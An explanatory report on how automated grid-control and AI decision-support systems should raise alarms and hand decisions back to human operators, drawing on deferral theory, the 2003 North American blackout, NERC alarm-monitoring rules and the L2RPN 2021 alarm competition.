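# How AI systems should raise an alarm and hand decisions back to people

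## When a system should raise an alarm or hand back a decision

Many automated systems work next to a person who can take over. Software plans power flows, steers cars, flies aircraft and writes code, and most of the time it needs no help. When a situation exceeds what the software can handle, safety depends on whether it sends a signal, how early the signal arrives, and whether the person who receives it can still do something useful. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied when a classifier should decline to answer. Psychologists who study industrial control rooms have examined the state a person is in when they take over.

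In the control room of a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries electricity between regions, an operator receives the system's signals and can decide or act in its place. The operator has to prevent congestion, which occurs when the flow on a line exceeds what the line can safely carry. An overloaded line heats up and expands until automatic protection disconnects it. Its flow then moves to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes one operator's morning. At 7:00 she starts to watch two areas. The forecast shows a possible incident in area 2 at about 8:30. Only one preventive action would help, and she has a couple of minutes to decide whether to start it. Another incident may follow in area 1 at about 9:00, with three corrective actions to choose from.

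This operator might also have an assistant program that normally proposes an action for every forecast overload. If she asks it about the 8:30 incident and the recommendations panel stays empty, the program may still be computing, may have tried every option without success, or may have crashed ten minutes ago. She can't tell which of these has happened, and each calls for a different next step.

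Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision-support tools in a transmission operator's control room. It offers sets of plans for managing congestion up to 24 hours ahead and leaves every choice to the human operator. The paper lists "meta-awareness" among the abilities that developers still have to build. The part of meta-awareness that matters for alarms is self-assessment, a system's estimate of whether it can do the task at hand.

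An alarm is a signal to get the operator's attention because the system is failing or predicts that it will. In a hand-back, the system passes a decision or control to the operator, which an alarm alone does not do. Deferral is the system's choice to leave a particular decision to a person, while abstention means giving no answer or recommendation, whether or not anyone takes over. The empty panel is an abstention. If the program had put the question to the operator, it would have been a deferral, and she would have known that the decision was hers. A fallback is what the system does by itself if no person takes over in time. Leaving the grid as it is counts as a fallback, even if nobody designed it as one.

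### Two triggers

A system should call the operator in two situations. The first is when it has no valid recommendation to give, which leaves the panel empty. The second is when circumstances change after a decision and the reasons for it no longer hold. Suppose that at 7:00 the operator orders a power station to start up to guard against the incident forecast for 9:00. In the scenario of Marot and colleagues, a simulation at 8:00 may show that the forecast problem in area 1 has disappeared. A maintenance crew may also have taken a line out of service that the simulation still treats as available. The 7:00 order then serves no purpose or makes matters worse.

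Decisions that events have overtaken are harder to detect. A program that searches for an action and finds none can detect that its output is empty. The power station's program has no such sign to check. Its plan was valid at 7:00 and is still in the log at 8:00, and no computation has failed. Detecting the change requires a monitor, a component that watches the system, its inputs or its assumptions and can set off an alarm. The monitor needs a record of what the decision was based on, such as a particular forecast or a particular line being in service, so that it can compare this with current conditions.

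### Four states behind an empty panel

"No valid recommendation" covers four different states, and the operator needs a different message in each.

| State of the system | What the message should contain | What the operator can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No solution exists within the limits set | The limits that stand in the way | Relax a limit, for example by cutting some consumption |
| The search ran out of time | How much the search covered, and the best candidate so far | Allow more time, narrow the search, or try an action from experience |
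| The system has a solution but too little confidence in it | The solution, the estimated chance of success and the reason for doubt | Check it in a simulator, or look for the missing information |
| The system has a solution but no authority to carry it out | The action, its expected effect and the time by which she must answer | Approve, change or refuse it |

A program should report "no solution" only if it has proved that none exists, and a long search without a result doesn't prove that. If the search merely ran out of time and the program reports "no solution", the operator may cut off consumers when ten more minutes of computing, or her own knowledge of the area, would have found a switching action. If the program has proved that no solution exists but reports only that it ran out of time, she wastes time waiting for a search that cannot succeed.

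A system that reports low confidence should also give the reason. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, distinguishes two sources of low confidence, ambiguity and novelty. Ambiguity means that the model cannot recover the right relation between input and answer, either because similar inputs lead to different outcomes or because the model is too simple in form. More data will not necessarily fix this. Novelty means that the input differs too much from anything in the training data, for instance because a sensor has broken or conditions have drifted. An operator who learns that the input is novel would check the sensor first. If the problem is ambiguity, the sensor is probably fine and she needs information that the model lacks. Marot and colleagues make a similar recommendation for grid assistants,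 which they think should show an uncertainty together with its probable cause, such as missing data or a poor forecast.

Developers have adopted parts of this idea. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, lists an alarm function among the components of AINETUS, its open-source grid assistant. LF Energy, which supports open-source software for the power sector, lists uncertainty estimation as one of the assistant's core components. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case in which the assistant alerts the operator when data limitations prevent full autonomy. These descriptions of the design are not evidence of how well the alarms work.

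An AI system may lack the authority to act on a plan even when it rates the plan as almost certain to work. In air traffic management, for example, supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace. One proposed level of automation there is "management by consent", in which the AI system acts only with a person's approval.

### How late is too late

The system's message has to reach the operator while they can still act on it. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, a 2025 *iScience* paper by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, defines the last time to decide as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. In the paper's example of an overloaded line, someone has to intervene early enough for the action to work before heat expansion forces the automatic disconnection.

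In the area 2 incident, the deadline is 8:30. If the one available action takes 85 minutes to work, the operator must decide by 7:05. Lead time is the interval between the alarm and the moment the failure takes effect, so an alarm at 7:00 has a lead time of 90 minutes but leaves her only five minutes to decide. If she needs ten minutes to understand the problem and test the action in her simulator, the alarm should reach her by 6:55.

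Each possible action has its own last time to decide, so one incident can have several. Marot and colleagues point out that switching a line is quick, whereas starting up production can take a few hours. Suppose that for the 9:00 incident in area 1, switching takes five minutes and starting a generator takes two hours. The last time to decide is then 8:55 for the switch and 7:00 for the generator. The decision can wait for the 8:00 simulation if switching will be enough, but if it won't, by 8:00 it is too late to have the generator running by 9:00.

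A search that runs too long has the same effect. An assistant that looks for a solution until 8:00 and only then reports failure leaves the operator with fewer options, because it is too late for the slow actions. The assistant should therefore raise the alarm while the operator still has time to think and then choose the slowest action she might need. It can continue searching after the alarm.

### When asking is worth its cost

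Calling the operator about every decision would prevent late alarms but defeat the purpose of the assistant. Whether to call her about a particular decision depends on how the expected harm of calling compares with that of not calling.

Suppose that the system has a candidate decision which is right with probability p. An error costs L. Asking the operator costs h, which covers her time, the interruption and the delay. She makes mistakes as well, with probability q. If the system acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. If it asks, the cost is h for certain, plus qL for her possible error. It should defer when

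(1 − p)L > h + qL,

which is the same as p < 1 − q − h/L.

With L = 100, h = 5 and q = 0.02, the expected loss from asking is 5 + 2 = 7, so the system should ask when p is below 0.93. A system with a 95% chance of being right should go ahead, since acting alone has an expected loss of 5, but at 90% it should ask, since that loss rises to 10.

Raising the stakes to L = 1,000 raises the threshold only to 0.975, and no stake can raise it above 0.98, because beyond that point the operator errs more often than the system does. Her error rate, q, affects the threshold much more. If a late alarm leaves her two minutes when she needed twenty, and q rises to 0.20, the threshold falls to 0.75 (with L back at 100). By the formula, the system should then keep many decisions that it should have handed to her half an hour earlier.

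The rule is meant for a system that has a solution but doubts it, so a system with no solution has no value of p to use. If doing nothing means that the failure occurs, asking is better than doing nothing whenever h + qL is less than L. This will usually be true unless the operator can't solve the problem either. A system that lacks authority must ask whatever the value of p.

An earlier form of this rule comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described an optimum rule for rejecting an input instead of classifying it. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) traces the subject to Chow's 1957 paper. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the principle that a classifier abstains when its expected loss on an input exceeds the cost of rejecting it. With two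 classes, an error cost of 1 and a rejection cost of 0.2, the classifier answers only if one class has a probability above 0.8. The deferral rule reduces to this one when L = 1 and q = 0, with h as the rejection cost.

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same penalty, no matter who handles the case afterwards or how well. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the first version that includes a human expert's decisions in the penalty, under the name "learning to defer". Here, the term qL includes them. Researchers in this field now treat abstention as the special case of deferral with a single expert and a constant penalty. The more general version lets the penalty for using the expert vary from case to case, which is more realistic than a single q because the inputs that a grid assistant can't handle may well be hard for the operator too.

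A more serious weakness is that, in practice, models estimate p from data. Chow's rule is optimal if the classifier's confidence scores are the true probabilities, but Hendrickx and colleagues consider it inappropriate when the scores are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reaches the same conclusion and proposes separate thresholds for separate classes. In the example above, a system that reports 0.95 on decisions it gets right only 85% of the time will act alone at an average cost of 15, when asking would have cost 7. Such a system is poorly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence doesn't match its observed rate of success.

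However, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that a probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The grid assistant's probabilities could be badly wrong over most of the range and it would still defer correctly, as long as they fell on the correct side of 0.93. Novel inputs are the exception. Hendrickx and colleagues note that most models trained only to tell classes apart contain no information about how typical an input is. Such a model can report high confidence on an input unlike any it was trained on, which puts it on the wrong side of any threshold. A separate monitor that compares inputs with the training data handles this problem better than a stricter threshold would.

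### Rare failures and unreliable alarms

When a system fails less often, a smaller share of its alarms are real, provided the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stay the same. For example, an assistant might get 1 decision in 1,000 wrong and have a monitor that detects 90% of the failures but also raises an alarm on 1% of the sound decisions. Over 100,000 decisions, there will be 100 failures. The monitor catches 90 of them and misses 10, which are called missed alarms. It also raises false alarms on 1% of the 99,900 sound decisions, or 999. The operator receives 1,089 alarms, of which 90, or about 8%, are real.

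Improving detection hardly helps, since even a monitor that caught every failure would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 9%. Cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% of sound decisions would raise it to 47%. The share also depends on how often the assistant fails. If it failed ten times as often, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be real. Engineers who make the assistant more reliable without changing the monitor therefore increase the share of alarms that are false, and unintentionally teach the operator to ignore the monitor.

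An alarm that is wrong eleven times in twelve can still be worth answering. Using the earlier figures, the average loss is 8.3 if the operator ignores it (an 8.3% chance of losing 100) and 7 if she answers it. This small advantage assumes that she still errs only 2% of the time when she responds. If her error rate rises above about 3.3%, answering leads to a larger average loss than ignoring. An operator who has just dismissed eleven false alarms may well look less carefully at the twelfth. This is why there is interest in an attention budget, which limits how many alarms a system may send in a given period.

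The absence of an alarm is also evidence. In this example, it lowers the chance of failure from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If the monitor has stopped working, the chance stays at about 1 in 1,000, but the operator's screen looks the same, so she assumes that everything is working normally. A failure that produces no signal, like this one, is called a silent failure.

### The operator who has only watched

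In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on process plants and aircraft, Bainbridge (1983) cited vigilance studies showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but she asked who would notice if the alarm itself was not working properly. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can. She therefore argued that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

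Her best-known argument is that a person who only supervises loses the practice needed to take over after an alarm. Manual skills deteriorate without use, particularly the sense of when and how strongly to act, and so does the ability to recall how the plant behaves. An operator with years of experience may have become an inexperienced one by the time the automation hands back control. Something has gone wrong by then, so the situation is likely to be unusual and to require more skill than average.

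An alarm should also leave the operator time to understand the situation. Bainbridge reported that manual operators might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has only minimal information to go on. The calculation for area 2 allowed the operator ten minutes, but with Bainbridge's figures the alarm would have to arrive between 6:35 and 6:50.

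Her paper is a short argument that relies entirely on other people's studies, and the plants it describes are four decades old. Researchers working on AI for power grids have still adopted it. Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead control-room staff to rely on the assistant and gradually lose their expertise. Mussi and colleagues also say that people lose skills they do not use for long periods. Both papers set out a research programme and cite earlier work for this effect instead of measuring it in grid operators, so it is uncertain how fast operators would lose their skills.

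If the effect is real, q in the deferral rule falls as operators lose practice. Each decision the system keeps avoids a question today but takes away a little of the practice on which the operator's next answer depends. A designer who measures q on people fresh from manual work, and then sets the threshold for the next ten years, will overestimate what a hand-back can achieve. Bainbridge proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She suspected that the most successful automation, which rarely needs intervention, might require the most spending on training. She saw no use in calling the operator for failures that develop within seconds and without warning. A plant where such failures can occur needs a reliable automatic response, and she concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable,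 they should not build the plant.

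## The failed solver and the silent alarm in the 2003 blackout

Bainbridge asked in 1983 who would notice if an alarm itself stopped working. On 14 August 2003, the alarm system failed at FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, and operators worked for almost an hour and a half before they reported the failure. Soon afterwards, a blackout hit parts of eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) also describes a separate failure at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of FirstEnergy's grid and 36 others. A MISO program that was supposed to calculate the state of the grid could not reach an acceptable solution.

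### Lines, overloads and cascades

Nobody can steer power onto a particular transmission line without expensive special equipment. Power divides among all the available paths, and more of it flows along the paths with less impedance (opposition to alternating current).

Each line has a normal rating, which limits its everyday flow, and an emergency rating, which is often higher but applies only for a limited time. A line sags as it expands in the heat, and if it comes too close to a tree, current can jump to the tree and run to the ground. Automatic relays detect the short circuit and open the breakers at the ends of the line. Engineers call this a trip. The breakers may close again automatically, but if the fault persists, they lock out and the line stays out of service.

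A cascade occurs when such trips spread to other lines and generators over a widening area. The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has started, so operators have to act beforehand. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), which wrote the industry's rules, required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After any such loss, they had at most 30 minutes to restore this margin. No meter measures the margin, so software has to calculate it.

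### How a state estimator fails

Control rooms receive measurements from only some of the grid's equipment, and some readings are wrong or late. A state estimator combines the readings with a model of the network, including a list of the lines in service, and calculates the voltages and flows that fit best. A separate program, contingency analysis, uses this estimate to test what would overload if a particular line or generator failed.

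Suppose that three identical lines supply a town that uses 900 megawatts (MW), and that one has tripped. Meters on the other two read 450 MW each. If the model still lists all three lines as in service, they must share the flow equally, so the estimator looks for a single flow f for each line. A common method is to minimise the sum of the squared differences between the calculated and measured values:

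2(f − 450)² + (3f − 900)².

The best fit is f ≈ 327, which is about 123 MW below each line's reading and makes the town's total consumption about 82 MW too high. These discrepancies between the model and the measurements are the mismatch. Either a faulty meter or an outage missing from the model could cause a large one. Once someone marks the third line as out of service, f = 450 fits every reading exactly.

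### MISO's afternoon

MISO's estimator normally ran every five minutes. MISO considered it still under development, and the model did not yet receive the status of every line automatically. The times below come from the Task Force's main account and its separate chronology of computer events, whose times are approximate.

| Time | At MISO |
| --- | --- |
| 12:12 | A line of the utility Cinergy goes out of service, but MISO's model still lists it as available. |
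| 12:15 | The estimator returns a solution with too large a mismatch. |
| 12:40 | An engineer switches off the automatic run while he looks for the cause. |
| 13:00 | He has corrected the line's status, and a manual run gives a good solution. Contingency analysis succeeds at 13:07. |
| 13:30 | He goes to lunch, having forgotten to switch the automatic run back on. |
| 14:02 | The Stuart-Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips. The model still lists it as available. |
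| 14:40 | A colleague notices that the estimator is not solving. The automatic run resumes at 14:44, but the mismatch returns. |
| 15:08 | An engineer removes Stuart-Atlanta from the model and gets a valid solution. |
| 15:09 | Operators check their outage schedule and tell him that the line is in service. He puts it back, and the next run fails. |
| 15:29 | MISO phones PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, and learns that the line tripped at 14:02. |
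| 15:41 | Contingency analysis succeeds again. |
| 16:04 | Both programs are back in full automatic operation. |

The mismatch at 12:15 was a useful signal, and it reached an engineer who could act on it. It didn't identify the missing line, but the engineer found the line within 45 minutes. Switching off the automatic run was a normal part of this work, but the Task Force mentions no alarm to remind anyone that it was still off. A colleague discovered this 100 minutes after the good solution at 13:00.

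The second search took longer because the operators trusted their schedule over the engineer's diagnosis. The utility that owned Stuart-Atlanta had not promptly posted the outage in the industry's shared database, so a check there found nothing either. MISO lost 21 minutes between the engineer's correct diagnosis at 15:08 and the phone call at 15:29.

Meanwhile, FirstEnergy's grid had become less secure. Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, had shut down at 13:31. After the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped at 15:05, the loss of one more major line, Hanna-Juniper, would push another past its emergency rating. MISO's valid solution at 15:08 could not have shown this, because it used measurements from about 15:04, before Harding-Chamberlin tripped. Hanna-Juniper tripped at 15:32, nine minutes before the contingency analysis worked again.

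MISO did receive alarms about breakers opening on FirstEnergy's grid, but an operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. MISO learned of the Harding-Chamberlin trip only when staff reviewed the log that evening. The Task Force also reports that MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations at around 15:00, including some on FirstEnergy's grid. This is hard to reconcile with the Task Force's finding that the tool was effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. If the violations did appear, the operators may have had too many warnings to pick out the important ones.

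### FirstEnergy's silent alarm

FirstEnergy's alarm software checked incoming data for equipment that had changed status or crossed a limit, and alerted operators with sounds and on-screen signals. Shortly after 14:14, it kept running but could not finish processing one event, and new data piled up until the memory set aside for input overflowed. The rest of the control system generally kept collecting valid measurements and sending them to MISO and to American Electric Power (AEP), the utility to the south.

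| Time | Software and people | Grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives. | |
| 14:20 | Remote terminals start to fail, and the system pages the IT staff. | |
| 14:27 | | The Star-South Canton line trips and recloses. |
| 14:32 | AEP phones about the trip. FirstEnergy has no record of it. | |
| 14:41 | The main server fails. The stalled alarm program moves to the backup. | |
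| 14:54 | The backup fails too. | |
| 15:05 | | Harding-Chamberlin trips at 44% of its emergency rating. |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the main server, but the alarm program stays frozen. | |
| 15:19 | AEP phones again. The operator replies that he has no alarms and sees no problem. | |
| 15:32 | | Hanna-Juniper trips at 88% of its emergency rating. |
| 15:41 | | Star-South Canton locks out at 93% of its emergency rating. |
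| 15:42 | An operator tells the IT staff that nothing seems to be updating. | |
| 16:05 | | The overloaded Sammis-Star line trips, and the cascade begins. |

The system automatically paged the IT staff, not the operators, when the terminals and both servers failed. The investigators found no sign that the IT staff told the control room, either when they began work at 14:54 or after the restart at 15:08. The restart diagnostics showed every expected process running, so the IT staff believed they had solved the problem, and they didn't ask the operators whether alarms were arriving.

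The operators had only indirect clues that the alarms had failed. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds. The pens on the paper charts drew flat lines because they repeated the last valid value. One operator's log has an entry at 14:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether he wrote it then or added it later. If he wrote it at the time, there is no indication that he told his colleagues.

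The operators had come to treat the absence of alarms as evidence that nothing had tripped. They dismissed AEP's calls on that basis, although the trips AEP reported had really happened. Because the alarm program had stalled, it would have shown no new alarms whether or not anything had tripped.

Eighty-eight minutes passed between the last valid alarm and the 15:42 conversation. According to the investigators' model, the grid could still have withstood the loss of any single line or generator for the first 51 of those minutes. A warning in that period that the alarm system had failed would have given the operators time to monitor the grid in other ways, such as checking screens by hand and phoning their neighbours.

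The delay also made the repair riskier. At 15:42 the staff discussed a "cold reboot", a full shutdown and restart of the control system. They decided against it because the grid was already precarious and they would have had even less information during the restart. A cold reboot early the next morning fixed the alarms. At 14:20 the same step would have been much less risky, although FirstEnergy said its IT staff had never seen this type of failure and did not know how to correct it.

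### Trees, voltage and load shedding

Harding-Chamberlin, the first line to trip, was carrying less than half of its rated flow when it touched a tree that FirstEnergy had allowed to grow too tall. Better software would not have prevented this. Hanna-Juniper and Star-South Canton also tripped after touching overgrown trees, though both were within their emergency ratings. The Task Force said the most important causes were the tree contacts and the computer failures that left FirstEnergy's operators unaware of the state of their grid. It also blamed FirstEnergy for failing to understand how vulnerable voltages were around Cleveland and Akron, and blamed the organisations overseeing the grid, including MISO, for inadequate diagnostic support.

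With working alarms, the operators would have had an hour between the Harding-Chamberlin trip at 15:05 and the start of the cascade. NERC allowed 30 minutes to restore the margin, but Hanna-Juniper tripped after 26, so even operators who met the deadline could have been too late to prevent that second loss.

They also had few effective actions available. At 15:35 AEP asked PJM to arrange a 350 MW cut in power transfers to relieve Star-South Canton. Such cuts usually take effect 30 to 60 minutes after a coordinator issues them, so this one could not have begun before 16:05, and the investigators calculated that it would have made little difference. The only effective remedy was load shedding, or disconnecting customers to reduce the flow. In the investigators' model, cutting 500 to 1,000 MW around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have improved conditions, though the tree might still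 have brought down Star-South Canton. A cut of 1,500 MW would have been needed to prevent the loss of Sammis-Star just before it tripped.

FirstEnergy's operators might not have disconnected that many customers even with perfect information. They had no automatic load-shedding scheme and no simulator training for emergencies, and they had never experienced a major disturbance. By about 15:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, but FirstEnergy still didn't declare an emergency or shed load. The Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57, when its relays responded to high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had gone offline.

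### Heartbeats, watchdogs and the age of a solution

Engineers can detect a stalled alarm program with a heartbeat, a short message that the program sends at fixed intervals while it is working. Each message resets a timer called a watchdog. If the messages stop, the timer runs out and alerts the operator. With a heartbeat every minute and a three-minute timer, FirstEnergy's operators would have known about the stall by about 14:18, more than 45 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped.

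Whether a heartbeat reveals a stalled alarm program depends on what it tests. FirstEnergy's program was still running after it stalled, so a heartbeat that confirmed only that it was running might have continued all afternoon. A safer design would send a test event through the same queue as the real data and issue the heartbeat only when the corresponding test alarm came out. At FirstEnergy, the test event would have been stuck behind the event that caused the stall, and the heartbeat would have stopped.

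The watchdog should run on separate hardware. On FirstEnergy's main server it would have failed at 14:41, and if it had moved to the backup with the other programs, it would have failed again at 14:54. It also needs its own light or buzzer in the control room, because the stalled alarm program can't deliver its warning. Since the watchdog can fail too, one solution is a lamp that stays lit only while the watchdog powers it, so that the lamp also goes out if the watchdog dies.

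MISO's estimator needed a different check, because its last solution was correct when the engineer obtained it but then went out of date. The screen should show the age of the last valid solution, counted from when the measurements were taken. A display set to turn red after ten minutes, or two missed runs, would have done so by about 13:10. A colleague didn't discover the problem until 14:40. An AI assistant that relies on the estimator for the state of the grid would also need the solution's age.

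MISO also needed an alarm for when the automatic run was off, because the age of a solution doesn't explain why it is old. Engineers have good reasons to switch off the automatic run, so an immediate alarm would be a nuisance. A reminder after 30 minutes would have come at 13:10, when the engineer had finished his correction but had not yet gone to lunch. If he had then turned the automatic run back on, the estimator would probably have shown the Stuart-Atlanta mismatch by about 14:07. If MISO had still needed about 50 minutes to identify the line, it would have had a valid solution just before 15:00. The benefit would then have depended on whether the model registered the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line, which happened a few minutes later.

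### What the rules now require

The Task Force made 46 recommendations. The most important was for Congress to make reliability standards mandatory, because NERC had relied on voluntary compliance. Others called for better real-time tools for operators and coordinators, procedures for managing IT, enforceable standards for keeping trees away from lines, and better training. The Task Force also wanted to protect operators from liability or retaliation if they shed load under approved guidelines. By then, MISO had already completed its state estimator, which had been in operation since 31 December 2003, according to FMLink's *Improved state estimator gives Midwest ISO comprehensive view of power grid* (2004).

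In 2003 NERC had no detailed requirements for monitoring and testing critical control-room software. Its later standard, *TOP-010-1*, requires transmission operators to have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators, the people running the grid, when the alarm processor fails. Paging only the IT staff, as FirstEnergy's system did, would not meet this requirement. NERC imposes the same duty on reliability coordinators, the role MISO had in 2003.

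NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives heartbeat and watchdog monitors as examples of ways to monitor an alarm processor. The monitor must not fail at the same time as the alarm processor, but it may be part of the same monitoring system. NERC dropped the word "independent" from the requirement during drafting, so using separate hardware goes beyond the rule. A company can also offer system specifications as evidence of compliance, though they are weaker evidence than a live test that the monitor would catch a stall like FirstEnergy's.

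The standard also requires procedures for showing operators the quality of their data. NERC's examples of poor data include readings that have not updated within a set time. Checking for these would have exposed the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts. For the results of tools such as state estimators, the example quality criteria are solution tolerances, mismatches with real-time data, and convergence (whether the calculation settled on an answer). MISO's 13:00 solution met those criteria, so a display that reported only its quality at 13:00 could still have shown it as good at 14:40.

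## A power-grid assistant that must warn before it fails

NERC's rule deals with alarm software that has stopped working. But an AI assistant can be working properly and still meet a situation it cannot handle, which a heartbeat would not reveal. In 2021 RTE, the French transmission operator, held a competition on this problem. Entrants wrote programs, called agents, that ran a simulated power grid on their own and had to warn an imaginary operator before losing control of it.

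In *Learning to run a power network with trust*, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) preferred an assistant that signals when its confidence is low to one that attaches a confidence level to every action it proposes. An operator would have to keep reading those levels, and constant supervision may be more than a person can physically sustain. The competition attracted 100 participants. Its official page, CodaLab's *L2RPN ICAPS 2021* (2021), lists a $13,000 reward and a final test that ran each entrant's last successful submission once, on private data.

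### The grid and the adversary

The simulated grid was a third of the IEEE 118-bus system, a standard test network. Each of the 24 test scenarios covered a week in 2,016 five-minute steps. At every step the agent received the complete state of the grid, including the flow on each line and the consumption at each node. It could switch lines or rearrange the connections inside a substation at little cost, or change the output of power stations at high cost. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions, but it could alter only one substation per step and could not act on the same equipment twice within 15 minutes.

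A line that stayed overloaded for about 15 minutes disconnected automatically. The scenario ended as soon as any consumption was lost, so load shedding, the remedy that FirstEnergy's operators needed in 2003, was not an option.

About once a day, at a random time, an adversary program disconnected one line for two to eight hours. It chose from a set of ten lines and picked the most heavily loaded ones up to four times as often as the others. The competition used the open-source simulator Grid2Op, and *Opponent Modeling*, part of the simulator's documentation, relates the adversary to the N-1 criterion. This criterion is the general form of NERC's rule about surviving the loss of one line or generator. An agent could simulate the effect of its next action on the current grid, but it could not foresee an attack.

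### The attention budget

The operator's attention was a number, α, with a maximum of 3. An alarm reduced it by 1, and each step without an alarm added 1.5/288, or 1.5 a day:

α(t+1) = α(t) − 1 after an alarm,

α(t+1) = min(3, α(t) + 1.5/288) otherwise.

The agent could send an alarm only if its budget, α, was at least 1. With a full budget it could send three in a row, but then it had to wait 16 hours for each further alarm. An agent that began the week with a full budget could send at most 13 alarms that week.

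In the deferral rule, the penalty for asking the operator was fixed at h. With a budget, the penalty for an alarm depends on how much attention is left. Suppose α is 1.2 at 03:00. An alarm would reduce it to 0.2, and the agent could not send another until shortly before 16:00. If attacks come at random about once a day, there is roughly a 40% chance of one in that time, and the agent could not warn anyone about it. With a full budget, the same alarm would leave enough for two more.

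### How the competition scored an alarm

Each alarm had to identify which of three areas of the grid was in trouble. It counted only if it came 10 to 60 minutes before the failure, and the ideal was 35. The organisers considered ten minutes too short for an operator to study the problem, and an alarm more than an hour ahead not selective enough. The competition used the same window for every failure, regardless of the last time to decide.

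A week without a failure scored 100, however many alarms the agent had sent. A failure without a valid alarm scored −200. For a failure with a valid alarm m minutes ahead, the paper prints the formula

100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F,

where F is 1 if the alarm named the right area and 0.67 if it did not. If an agent sent several valid alarms, the best one counted. The alarm score made up 30% of the final score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%.

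An alarm that comes 40 minutes before the failure and names the wrong area is 5 minutes from the ideal time, so the printed formula gives 100 × (1 − 5/25) × 2/3, or about 53. The paper's results table gives 64, which is the score if the timing error is squared, as in 100 × (1 − (5/25)²) × 2/3. The scores for the other alarms in the results also match the squared version.

| Minutes before failure (lower area factor) | Printed formula | Squared timing error | Score in the results |
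| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 13.3 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| 35 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 40 | 53.3 | 64 | 64 |
| 45 | 40 | 56 | 56 |

The squared version applies. Grid2Op's public code for rewarding alarms uses it, although that code halves the score for a wrong area instead of multiplying it by 2/3. The code for the 2021 competition score, also in Grid2Op, takes its alarm part from a different class, so the squared version's match with the published results is stronger evidence than the reward code. Squaring makes the score more tolerant of small timing errors, so an alarm ten minutes from the ideal time loses 16% of its value instead of 40%.

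The match also shows that the agents rarely pinpointed the problem. The two best agents sent nine valid alarms between them, and eight received the lower area factor. Grid2Op's public code also gives the lower factor to an alarm that names more than one area, so some of the eight may have been too broad rather than wrong.

The score drops abruptly at the edge of the window. Either formula gives 0 for an alarm sent exactly ten minutes ahead, but Grid2Op's code treats a score of 0 as no alarm, and the results show −200 for such cases. In one February scenario, both of the best agents lost the grid within two hours. One sent its alarm 15 minutes before its failure and scored 24, while the other sent its alarm 10 minutes before and scored −200. A single time step made a difference of 224 points, though a real operator would have had little time in either case.

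### What the two best agents did

The winner, an agent called Xd_silly, used a neural network to predict how its actions would change the lines' spare capacity. It searched through sequences of up to four actions and simulated the most promising ones. If a line was overloaded and the agent found no sequence that would relieve it, the agent had nothing to recommend and sent an alarm, unless it had sent one in the previous three steps. The alarm contained only an area, so an operator could not have known how much the search had covered.

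SupremaciaChina, which came second, used rules and simulation to choose actions from a database of effective ones, without planning ahead. Its alarm rules checked for overloads and disconnected lines and left at least five steps between alarms. The agent also had a model trained to estimate how appropriate an alarm would be at a given moment, and it could send one when the estimate exceeded 70%. In validation runs, adding this model to the rules improved the alarm score by a few points.

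Xd_silly and SupremaciaChina each kept the grid running in 16 of the 24 scenarios and failed in the other 8. Xd_silly gave a valid alarm before five of its failures and SupremaciaChina before four. The leaderboard in the preprint by Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) shows a wider gap, with alarm scores of 51.94 for Xd_silly and 31.17 for SupremaciaChina. That gap accounts for about 6 of the 10 points by which Xd_silly won overall. The scores for individual scenarios average about 55 and 41, so the leaderboard and the detailed analysis may come from different runs. With only eight failures each, a difference of one valid alarm is weak evidence that one method is better.

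Both agents sent an alarm before every failure, including the seven that scored −200. Of the alarms for those seven, six came exactly ten minutes before the failure and one came 75 minutes before. The late alarms often followed an attack on a high-voltage line that brought the grid down quickly. When a collapse takes only ten minutes, an agent that waits for an overload before sending an alarm cannot give 35 minutes' notice.

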